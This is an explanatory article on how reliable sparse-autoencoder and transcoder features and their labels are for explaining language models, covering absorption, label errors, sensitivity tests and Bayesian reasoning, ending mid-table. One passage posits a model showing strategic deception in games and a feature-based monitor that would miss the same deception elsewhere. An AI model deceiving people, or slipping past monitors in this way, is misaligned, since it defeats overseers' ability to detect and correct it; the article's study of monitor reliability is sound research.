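# How to judge feature-based explanations of neural networks when the features are imperfect

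## What a feature-based explanation is, and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its designers choose how it learns, but they do not write the computation it ends up performing, and its output alone does not reveal that computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal activity of such networks to explain their behaviour. Many of their explanations now use features, which are directions in that activity that researchers extract with a second network and describe in words, such as "Texas" or "known answer". A feature-based explanation names the features that were active while the model produced an answer and states how they contributed to it. The descriptions often fit the features imperfectly, and it is then not obvious how much of the explanation still holds.

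### From activations to features

As a model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation and written h. In Google's open model Gemma-2-9b, h has 3,584 entries. Each layer also contains thousands of simple units called neurons. Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because most neurons don't respond to just one concept, such as dogs or the past tense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

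Superposition is the usual explanation for why neurons mix meanings. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data in which each input feature occurred only rarely. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions in activation space. This overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. In such a network, a single neuron responds to many features because many of their directions lie partly along its axis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

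If concepts lie along directions, researchers can search for the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Cunningham and colleagues applied to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a list of feature strengths, z = f(h). In the basic design it multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each entry and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt activation is therefore the offset plus a few directions, each scaled by its strength. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

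‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. The list z is much longer than h. For example, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an SAE with 16,384 features for the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9b. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input.

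A transcoder also works through a few active features, but it learns to reproduce what a layer of the model computes from its input. This lets researchers link features from one layer to the next, which is why Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

In this training, a direction enters the dictionary, the full set of features, because it helps to rebuild activations with few active features, not because it matches a concept. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a dictionary can score well on reconstruction and still recover known features poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic experiment with 128 known features. An SAE that kept 20 features active per input recovered 98.4% of them, and one that kept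 50 active recovered 23.4%. In a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against, and training runs with different random seeds can produce substantially different dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) concludes that a feature is a learned approximation of the model rather than a part of it, as a neuron is.

The last step is to label the features. Usually a language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description of it.

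### One explanation from start to finish

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

To find out, the researchers replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder of 30 million features, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer on this one prompt. They labelled each important feature by looking at other texts on which it fires, and grouped features with related meanings. In the diagram, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, and "capital" features strengthen a "say a capital"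 group, which promotes saying the name of some capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin".

The diagram describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the diagram on the model itself. They used interventions, changing the strength of features inside the model and observing the effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

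In the most informative test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which "California" features became active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

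This is good evidence that the model uses some representation of the state to get from the city to the answer. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the exact capital that the explanation predicts, and the researchers had fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. The test is weaker evidence about the rest of the computation. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Because the researchers manipulated whole groups of features, the test's success does not show that any single feature's label is correct. The test also covers only one prompt in one model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives other researchers the means to go further, with 100 prompts built on the same pattern, half about US states and half about other countries.

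### Three sources of error

A label such as "Texas" stands at the end of a chain:

concept in the world → model's state → feature → label

A model's internal state represents a fact about the world, such as that Dallas is in Texas, correctly or incorrectly. The SAE or transcoder computes a feature from that state, and a person or a language model describes the feature in words. Any of these three steps can introduce an error, even when the other two are accurate.

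In a model error, the model itself represents the world incorrectly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Features labelled "known answer" were weakly active, although the model did not have the answer. In other prompts, these features suppress a group of features that leads the model to decline the question. The researchers suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer. If they are right, the "known answer" features fired where their label was false because the model itself misrepresented whether it had the answer.

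A dictionary error occurs when a feature misrepresents the model's state. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes an SAE feature that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations easily identifies the word's first letter. Another feature, which fires on variants of "short", now carries the "starts with S" information in its direction. This is called feature absorption, and the training objective encourages it because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two.

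A label error occurs when a label misdescribes its feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a feature that fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but which the public catalogue Neuronpedia lists under technical terms. Many labels are more accurate than this but still slightly misleading. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example fires on text about law and government in Texas. The short label did no harm in that example because the legal side of the feature hardly mattered to the answer, but the legal side could matter a lot in another prompt. A label may also name the right concept but omit which languages and scripts the feature tracks it in. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines this problem using Serbian, which people write in two alphabets.

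It is not always clear which link has failed. An expert working with Kim and colleagues found one feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires only on "state". Each generated description fit its feature, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only when comparing the two. Relabeling the first feature "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" would make the label accurate, but the dictionary would still divide the concept in an odd place. Similarly, if a researcher renames the "known answer" feature "familiar name", its activity on the Karpathy prompt is no longer a misfire. To find the source of an error, a researcher therefore needs evidence about the model's state that does not come from the feature, as Chanin and colleagues had from their classifier.

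### Counting hits and misses

Errors look the same, whatever their source, when a researcher compares a feature with its label. The researcher collects texts, decides whether the concept is present in each, and records whether the feature fires, meaning that its strength exceeds zero or another chosen threshold. The table below shows the results for an invented "Texas" feature and 10,000 passages, 100 of which are about Texas.

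| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 (hits) | 99 (misfires) |
| Feature silent | 20 (misses) | 9,801 (correct silences) |

Sensitivity is the share of passages with the concept on which the feature fires, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of passages without the concept on which it does not fire, here 9,801 out of 9,900, or 99%. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The feature fires on only 1% of the passages that do not concern Texas, but these passages are so numerous that they account for more than half of its firings. Precision therefore depends on how common the concept is in the collection.

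The usual way of labelling features uses only the top row. Someone reading the texts on which a feature fires can notice misfires, at least if the sample includes weak firings as well as strong ones, but will never see a miss. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for harmful requests. The examples look equally convincing whether it fires on all harmful requests or only some. If it fires on all of them, its role in the model can reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general, but if it fires on only some, the same analysis covers only those.

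Tian and colleagues define sensitivity slightly differently, as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. They have a language model write similar texts and count how often the feature fires. Because the language model never sees the feature's label, a bad label cannot lower this score. When a researcher instead takes the concept from the label, as in the table above, low sensitivity may reflect a poor dictionary or only a poor label. Similarly, the 99 misfires in the table could come from the model, the dictionary or the label, and these causes cannot be distinguished from the counts alone.

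### Four kinds of claim

How much these errors matter depends on what a researcher claims about the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, distinguish four kinds of claim that researchers easily confuse. A researcher can claim that a feature has a certain meaning, for instance that it fires on text about Texas. They can claim that it predicts the model's behavior, for instance that when it fires the model will probably name a Texan city, or will probably be wrong. They can claim that it plays a role in the computation, as Lindsey and colleagues do when they say that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas. Or they can claim that it gives control over the model, which requires only that changing the feature changes the output in the desired way.

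Some definitions of "feature" include several of these claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That is a reasonable standard, but SAE training does not test for either property, so we still have to check whether a unit of a learned dictionary meets it.

One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A classifier built on features may predict sentiment well from information that the model never uses in its decision. A feature may contribute to a computation even though removing it has no visible effect, because another pathway produces the same result. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its natural role is wrong.

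An error may therefore invalidate one claim about a feature without affecting another. The "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short", so it is not a complete detector of words that start with S, but this does not tell us what it does on the words where it fires. The "known answer" features were a poor guide to whether the model could name a paper by Karpathy. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer, which suggests that they had helped cause the mistake.

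## How often features miss their concept or fire for something else

Researchers now count a feature's misses by having language models write texts that should make it fire, then checking whether it does. Most features tested this way fire reliably on text like their own examples, but some features with convincing labels do not. Misfires are harder to count because the number depends on the label's wording and on how strongly the feature must fire before it is counted as firing.

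### Testing features on new examples

Tian and colleagues built an automatic test of sensitivity. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text for places where it fires and cut out snippets reaching ten tokens to either side. They kept the ten snippets with the strongest firings and sampled five others, favoring stronger ones. They gave these 15 snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked for ten new texts with the same properties. They then ran the new texts through the model under study and counted how many made the feature fire. A feature that fires on seven of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.7.

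Several earlier tests of neurons and SAE features generated their texts from the feature's label, but here the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini only the snippets. When they added automatically written labels in preliminary trials, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

The researchers looked most closely at an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. It has about a million features and was trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 passed a filter, and most of these scored well. People would normally trust 1,347 of them, because another language model could use their labels to predict when they fire, with a score of at least 0.9. But 82 of these trusted features (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (just under 2%) with 0.2 or less.

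Ten texts are a small sample for judging a single feature. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts in the long run would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82. The same feature would fire on two or fewer less than 0.2% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 23.

Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor texts. To check, the researchers had people rate 102 texts without knowing where each came from: 62 generated texts on which the feature had not fired, 24 real texts on which it fires, and 16 texts written for unrelated features. The raters found 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. Poor generation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the misses. Some features may still respond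 to a detail that people overlook, such as a particular sequence of tokens, that the generated texts lacked.

The results describe only fairly common features that respond to short stretches of text. The researchers dropped features for which they could not find 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, as well as features that often stopped firing once the surrounding text was gone. These two rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Rare features, and features that depend on a long context, could do better or worse.

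A high sensitivity score also doesn't show that a feature covers the whole concept in its label, because the test only checks whether the feature fires on new texts that resemble its own examples. Suppose all 15 snippets for a "Texas" feature concern Texan courts. GPT-4.1-mini will write about Texan courts, the feature will fire every time, and its sensitivity will be 1.0 even if it doesn't fire on texts about Texan food and music. Small gaps can also go undetected. The "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" would probably score well, because few of the new texts would contain that word.

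Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. In Gemma Scope, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The filter removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so these averages describe somewhat different selections of features. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for how often features fire, and wider dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity in all seven SAE designs they compared on two smaller sets of SAEs. Part of the decline may come from how SAEs divide up general concepts.

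### Why general features split and develop gaps

A larger dictionary has room for more specific features. Where a small SAE has one feature for mathematics, a large one may have separate features for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* gives an example from Gemma Scope, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and use them together. Absorption is worse because the general feature looks intact but fails to fire on some cases of its concept, and nobody would guess this from its examples.

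A small calculation shows why training produces such gaps. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "the word short" as a direction t, where s and t are perpendicular and have length 1. Ignoring everything else, the activation is s on a word like "sun" and s + t on "short". The table compares two dictionaries, each with two features whose directions also have length 1.

| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
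|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first feature | s | s |
| Direction of the second feature | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Strengths on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "sun" | λ | λ |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss, however small λ is. The absorbing dictionary's penalty is about 30% lower on "short" and the same on every other S word. Training with a fixed number of active features also favours the absorbing dictionary, because it uses one fewer feature on "short" and leaves room for another.

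The saving depends on "short" always starting with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the merged direction would reconstruct those activations badly. *A is for Absorption* confirms this with a toy experiment that trained an SAE with four features on artificial activations generated from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with another, the SAE failed to recover them all, although it had enough features to do so. The general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature's direction became a mixture of both.

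In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also checked that the "short" feature carries the missing information. Its direction has a component along "starts with S" only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly. Setting it to zero changed the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

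They then looked for the same pattern across the alphabet in hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. It was more common in wide dictionaries and in those with few active features per input. Their measure counts a case only when all the first-letter features are inactive and one other feature clearly represents the letter, so it probably misses many. Changing the number of active features does not solve the problem, because SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with high precision but many misses, while those with many active features had fewer misses but more misfires.

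Outside spelling, absorption can produce something like a feature for "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A researcher who sees a dozen other cities among the examples that activate it most strongly will label it "U.S. cities" and be puzzled when it doesn't activate on a text about New York.

Splitting can also go so far that no general feature remains. Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" transcoder feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each candidate fired on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Each may track a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next, in which case the feature is coherent but the label "say during" is too broad. The researchers work around the problem by grouping such features by hand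 in their diagrams.

### What nested dictionaries repair

If sparsity rewards specific features for taking over from general ones, a different training objective might remove the reward. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed one, which they named after the Russian nesting dolls. The features stand in a fixed order. The first thousand, say, must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first four thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. Instead of a single reconstruction error, training minimises the sum

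Σₘ ‖h − (b + D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ)‖²

in which m runs over the chosen sizes, and D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ contain only the first m features. A separate rule limits how many features are active.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. The activation on "short" is s + t. If the general feature fires, the smallest dictionary misses only t, and its squared error is 1. If the general feature does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption now raises the squared error by 1 and lowers the penalty by only 0.59λ, and λ was 0.00003 in the toy experiment on absorption. The general feature therefore keeps firing, and the "short" feature only has to add t.

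Bussmann and colleagues found this behaviour in artificial data, where the general features stayed active alongside the specific ones. They also traced how ordinary SAEs lose a general feature in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma-2-2B, nested SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones with the same average number of active features. They also formed fewer composite features, such as a single "red triangle" feature in place of "red" and "triangle". Their reconstructions were slightly worse.

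This improvement applies to only one kind of miss. In the test by Tian and colleagues, the sensitivity of nested SAEs also fell as the dictionaries grew. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes that nesting leaves some known faults in place, and looks for ways to reduce redundancy and make features' meanings more stable. Nesting protects a general feature from absorption only if that feature is in an earlier block than its exceptions. When both first appear in the same block, no term in the objective includes one without the other, so the objective still rewards absorption. The small inner dictionaries may cause a separate problem, since *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break narrow SAEs.

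### Misses at the cutoff

Some misses have a simpler cause than absorption. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each input, a feature whose score has barely changed can drop out because others now score higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the features active on the original stayed active. In one case, where k was 128, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on a paraphrase with the same content, so it fired only on the original.

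Such cases were common among features the researchers call rare, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the average sensitivity of these features was 0.645 when k was 32 and 0.497 when k was 128. Features that fire on at least half of all inputs were much more stable. With a larger k, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording more easily reverses their order. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. A larger k also improved reconstruction, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would have meant choosing less stable features.

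These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls with width and rises slightly with the number of active features. In the GPT-2 experiments, quadrupling the width made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the GPT-2 dictionaries had at most 12,288 features, far fewer than those in Gemma Scope. When Huang and colleagues quadrupled the width of an SAE for Gemma-2-9b to 65,536 features and kept k the same, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 to 0.647. Another possible reason is that they averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. Their figures may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Both width and k probably matter, and the effect of k probably depends on the design of the SAE and on which features the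 researcher counts.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a test must preserve whatever the label says the feature responds to, so a paraphrase is a fair test only for some labels. If a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, a feature for a grammatical construction should still fire, but a feature for a word that was removed need not. Some of the dropouts in the GPT-2 experiments may be correct for this reason.

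Huang and colleagues also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a term to the training objective. It penalises the SAE when a feature active on the original text does not rank above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to develop the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was under two percentage points on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma-2-9b.

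### Why weak firings are less specific

Most misfires are weak. The encoder computes a feature's strength by scoring the activation along a learned direction and adding a constant, which is usually negative. Suppose that a text about Texas scores 10 along the direction of a "Texas" feature and that the constant is −2. The feature fires with strength 8. A text about Oklahoma shares part of the same direction and scores 3, so the feature fires with strength 1. Other texts may reach 3 through several slight overlaps, such as cowboys, oil and Spanish city names. Many different inputs can therefore make the feature fire weakly, but it usually takes something close to the concept to make it fire strongly.

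In a LessWrong post about a research project from autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest firings often seem to follow a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, look much noisier. A label based on the strongest firings may therefore describe a small and unusually tidy part of what the feature does.

Raising the threshold removes many misfires but also adds misses. In the invented example of 10,000 passages, the "Texas" feature had 80 hits and 99 misfires when any strength above zero counted. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 60 hits and 9 misfires. Precision rises from 45% to 87%, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. Someone searching a large archive for a few good examples would prefer the higher threshold, while someone screening for dangerous requests might not. A figure for how often a feature misfires is therefore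 hard to interpret without the threshold.

### How researchers score labels

Checking a label by hand against weak and strong firings is slow, and a dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers automate the checking as well as the labelling. One language model writes the label. A second receives the label and a set of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. EleutherAI, a research group, calls this detection scoring in its widely used open-source library Delphi. In a variant called fuzzing, the second model receives texts with individual tokens highlighted and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. The group estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

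A label's score depends heavily on which non-activating texts the test includes. Suppose that a feature fires only on text about Texan courts but has the label "legal text". If the other texts in the test are random web pages, hardly any will concern the law, and the label will score nearly 100%. If they include pages about courts in Ohio, the label will fail because it covers those pages too. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore try to refute labels with sentences that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. These harder tests showed that existing labelling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They improved the labels by revising each one repeatedly, following several branches of possible revisions, and by writing it as a list of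 separate components, so that a feature with two meanings can have both.

Even a demanding test of this kind mostly detects misfires. Its activating texts are ones the feature fired on, and its random texts rarely contain the concept, so a feature can miss half of all relevant texts without lowering its label's score much. This helps explain why Tian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.24, between such scores and sensitivity. A good score is also not firm evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned, since controls with untrained networks sometimes score about as well.

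*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without relying on examples. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can then label features it has never seen, including features from other SAEs. These labels describe what a feature adds when the SAE rebuilds an activation. They could help with absorption, because the direction of the "short" feature contains "starts with S", which its examples would hardly suggest. But the direction alone does not determine when the feature fires, so the label still needs to be tested against real text.

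### An audit of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. They required each label to be short, have clear boundaries, cover most of the feature's firings (including weaker ones and edge cases), and mention any clear effect on the model's output. 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed to meet these standards.

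Seven of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text before the feature fires, although the feature seemed better described by the words it makes the model more likely to produce next. Two were wrong, including one that said a feature responds to "short substrings" when it fires on tokens ending in "u". The last three were unclear or far too long, including one that used 89 words where the researchers needed 14. These three were badly written more than inaccurate, but the other 16 would mislead a reader about the feature.

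With only 50 features, the true failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and a half, and other dictionaries may differ. The researchers also chose the standards themselves. Even so, the audit's results are much less favourable than the automatic scores. Across 27 features, Delphi's labels averaged 83.8% on a combination of three such scores.

The researchers then had experts write labels for the same 27 features, with tools for testing prompts and steering the model. The experts' labels averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the experts described the full range of firings more accurately, but that the language model doing the scoring misapplied their more qualified labels. If so, a label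 can score higher because it is easier to apply, even if it is less accurate. They also see weak evidence that the features limit the scores, because many have no clean description. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since no independent measure established which labels were more accurate.

There is a more direct fix for labels that leave out a feature's effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five ways to score labels with less compute. One of them changes the feature's strength inside the model and tests whether the label accounts for the resulting change in the output. This method gave good explanations for some features that the usual methods could not explain.

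### Whether "reasoning" features respond to reasoning

Features for abstract concepts are the hardest to label, because the texts that contain these concepts tend to share many other properties. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and selecting the features whose firing differs most between the two. But step-by-step solutions also use the words "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature that detects only the word "wait" would easily be selected.

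Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how many features selected for reasoning respond to particular tokens or phrases even when no reasoning is added. They selected 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six open models. They then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases on which a feature fires most strongly into ordinary web text. This added no reasoning to the text, so a feature that tracks reasoning should hardly have responded. Yet between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, fired noticeably more strongly.

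That range includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the numbers. In the three models they examined most closely, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect. That is still far too many to trust a "reasoning" label based only on comparing two kinds of text.

The researchers put the features that did not respond to inserted tokens through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro studied the examples that activated a feature most strongly and guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning without changing the argument. A text without reasoning counted as a misfire if the feature reached at least half of its maximum strength on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the feature stayed below a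 twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three misfires and three misses. None of the 248 features tested met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along a single direction. The other is the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. Its total length is also about 1, but it is spread over 400 directions, with only about 0.05 in each. Suppose also that the dictionary contains exactly these 401 directions, all at right angles, and that the sparsity penalty has a weight λ of 0.2. Minimising the reconstruction error plus the penalty then subtracts λ/2, or 0.1,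 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, while nearly all the content directions drop to zero. On average, no more than about 5% of the content's squared length remains, and this share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

The calculation assumes a fixed and perfect dictionary. A real SAE learns its directions and could learn one for a common pattern of reasoning, so the result suggests that word detectors are likely but not inevitable.

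The search for counterexamples is a strict test. Weak firings are so noisy, and so many features have gaps, that ten rounds of deliberate attempts might well find three misfires and three misses for many features with sensible labels. The test is therefore good evidence that these features do not track reasoning reliably, but it does not measure how often they go wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues allow that a feature may mix typical phrases with some aspect of reasoning, or that a model may represent reasoning across many features. For the features they tested, most of the problem is the label. A feature that fires on "Let's break down" in any context misfires constantly under the label "reasoning" but may hardly misfire under the label "phrases that introduce an explanation".

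## What can be inferred when an imperfect feature fires or stays silent

A feature that sometimes misses what it is supposed to detect, or fires when it shouldn't, can still help explain a single output. It is much weaker evidence about how the model handles other inputs, and the fact that it didn't fire is often hardly evidence of anything.

### The case for demanding reliability

Tian and colleagues point out that a feature with gaps supports conclusions only about the inputs on which it fires, even though people read its label as a general claim. Suppose their "harmful request" feature fires on requests about weapons but not on requests about fraud. The feature's activity cannot show whether the model processes the two kinds of request differently, or processes them alike while the dictionary divides them between two features.

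An online post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, raises the further worry that an SAE's features may reflect the texts it was trained on more than the way the model computes, because the SAE learns to compress activations from those particular texts. In the post's hypothetical example, an SAE is trained on activations from a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk. One feature matches strategic deception in these games, but the model has no separate representation of it. The model's deception comes from a broader representation of power dynamics, and the cases in these games happen to produce similar activations. Anyone who used the feature to monitor the model elsewhere would miss deception that came from the same representation but produced different activations.

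That example is hypothetical, but a similar failure has occurred with probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The training sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

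Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation of truth to be uniform, so that researchers can read it the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. Without uniformity, researchers cannot assume that a probe that works on known facts will also work on questions nobody can answer yet, which are the questions for which people most want a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and cite weak evidence that current models lack a strong form of it. In one experiment, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when researchers negated the statements.

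### What a single output requires

An explanation of one output describes one run of the model. On the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" features fired and helped to produce "Austin". If the same features stay silent on a recipe for Texan chili, that doesn't change what they did on the Dallas prompt.

Requiring a feature to fire on a wide range of cases could lead researchers to reject correct explanations. Anthropic researchers looked for a general "say during" feature and found only narrow ones. If the model does use separate representations for different kinds of sentence, a correct explanation of each sentence will name a feature that stays silent on most of the others.

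Even so, researchers need other inputs to put the explanation into words. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that a single activation carries information only as part of a larger pattern, just as a single message is informative only to someone who has the code. The Dallas run alone can't show whether a feature stands for Texas, the American South or oil-producing states. Researchers learn this from the other texts on which the feature fires. If half of those texts were about Oklahoma, the feature might have the same effect on the answer, but nobody could justifiably say that the model had reached "Austin" by way of Texas.

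An explanation of one output can still be reliable if its features miss on other inputs, but not if they misfire often. A miss on the prompt being explained also matters, because the explanation will then leave out a step that the model may have taken.

### How a firing changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the value of a firing or a silence as evidence that the concept is present:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the concept is present) / (chance of the observation if the concept is absent)

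Suppose a feature fires on half of the inputs that contain its concept (a sensitivity of 0.5) and on one in a thousand of the inputs that do not (a false-firing rate of 0.001). When it fires, the fraction is 0.5/0.001, so the odds of the concept rise 500-fold. When it stays silent, the fraction is 0.5/0.999, so the odds only halve. The table shows the results for an input with an even chance of containing the concept, and for an input from a collection in which one in a thousand contains it.

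| Chance that the concept is present | Even odds at the start | 1 in 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the feature | 50% | 0.1% |
| After the feature fires | 99.8% | 33% |
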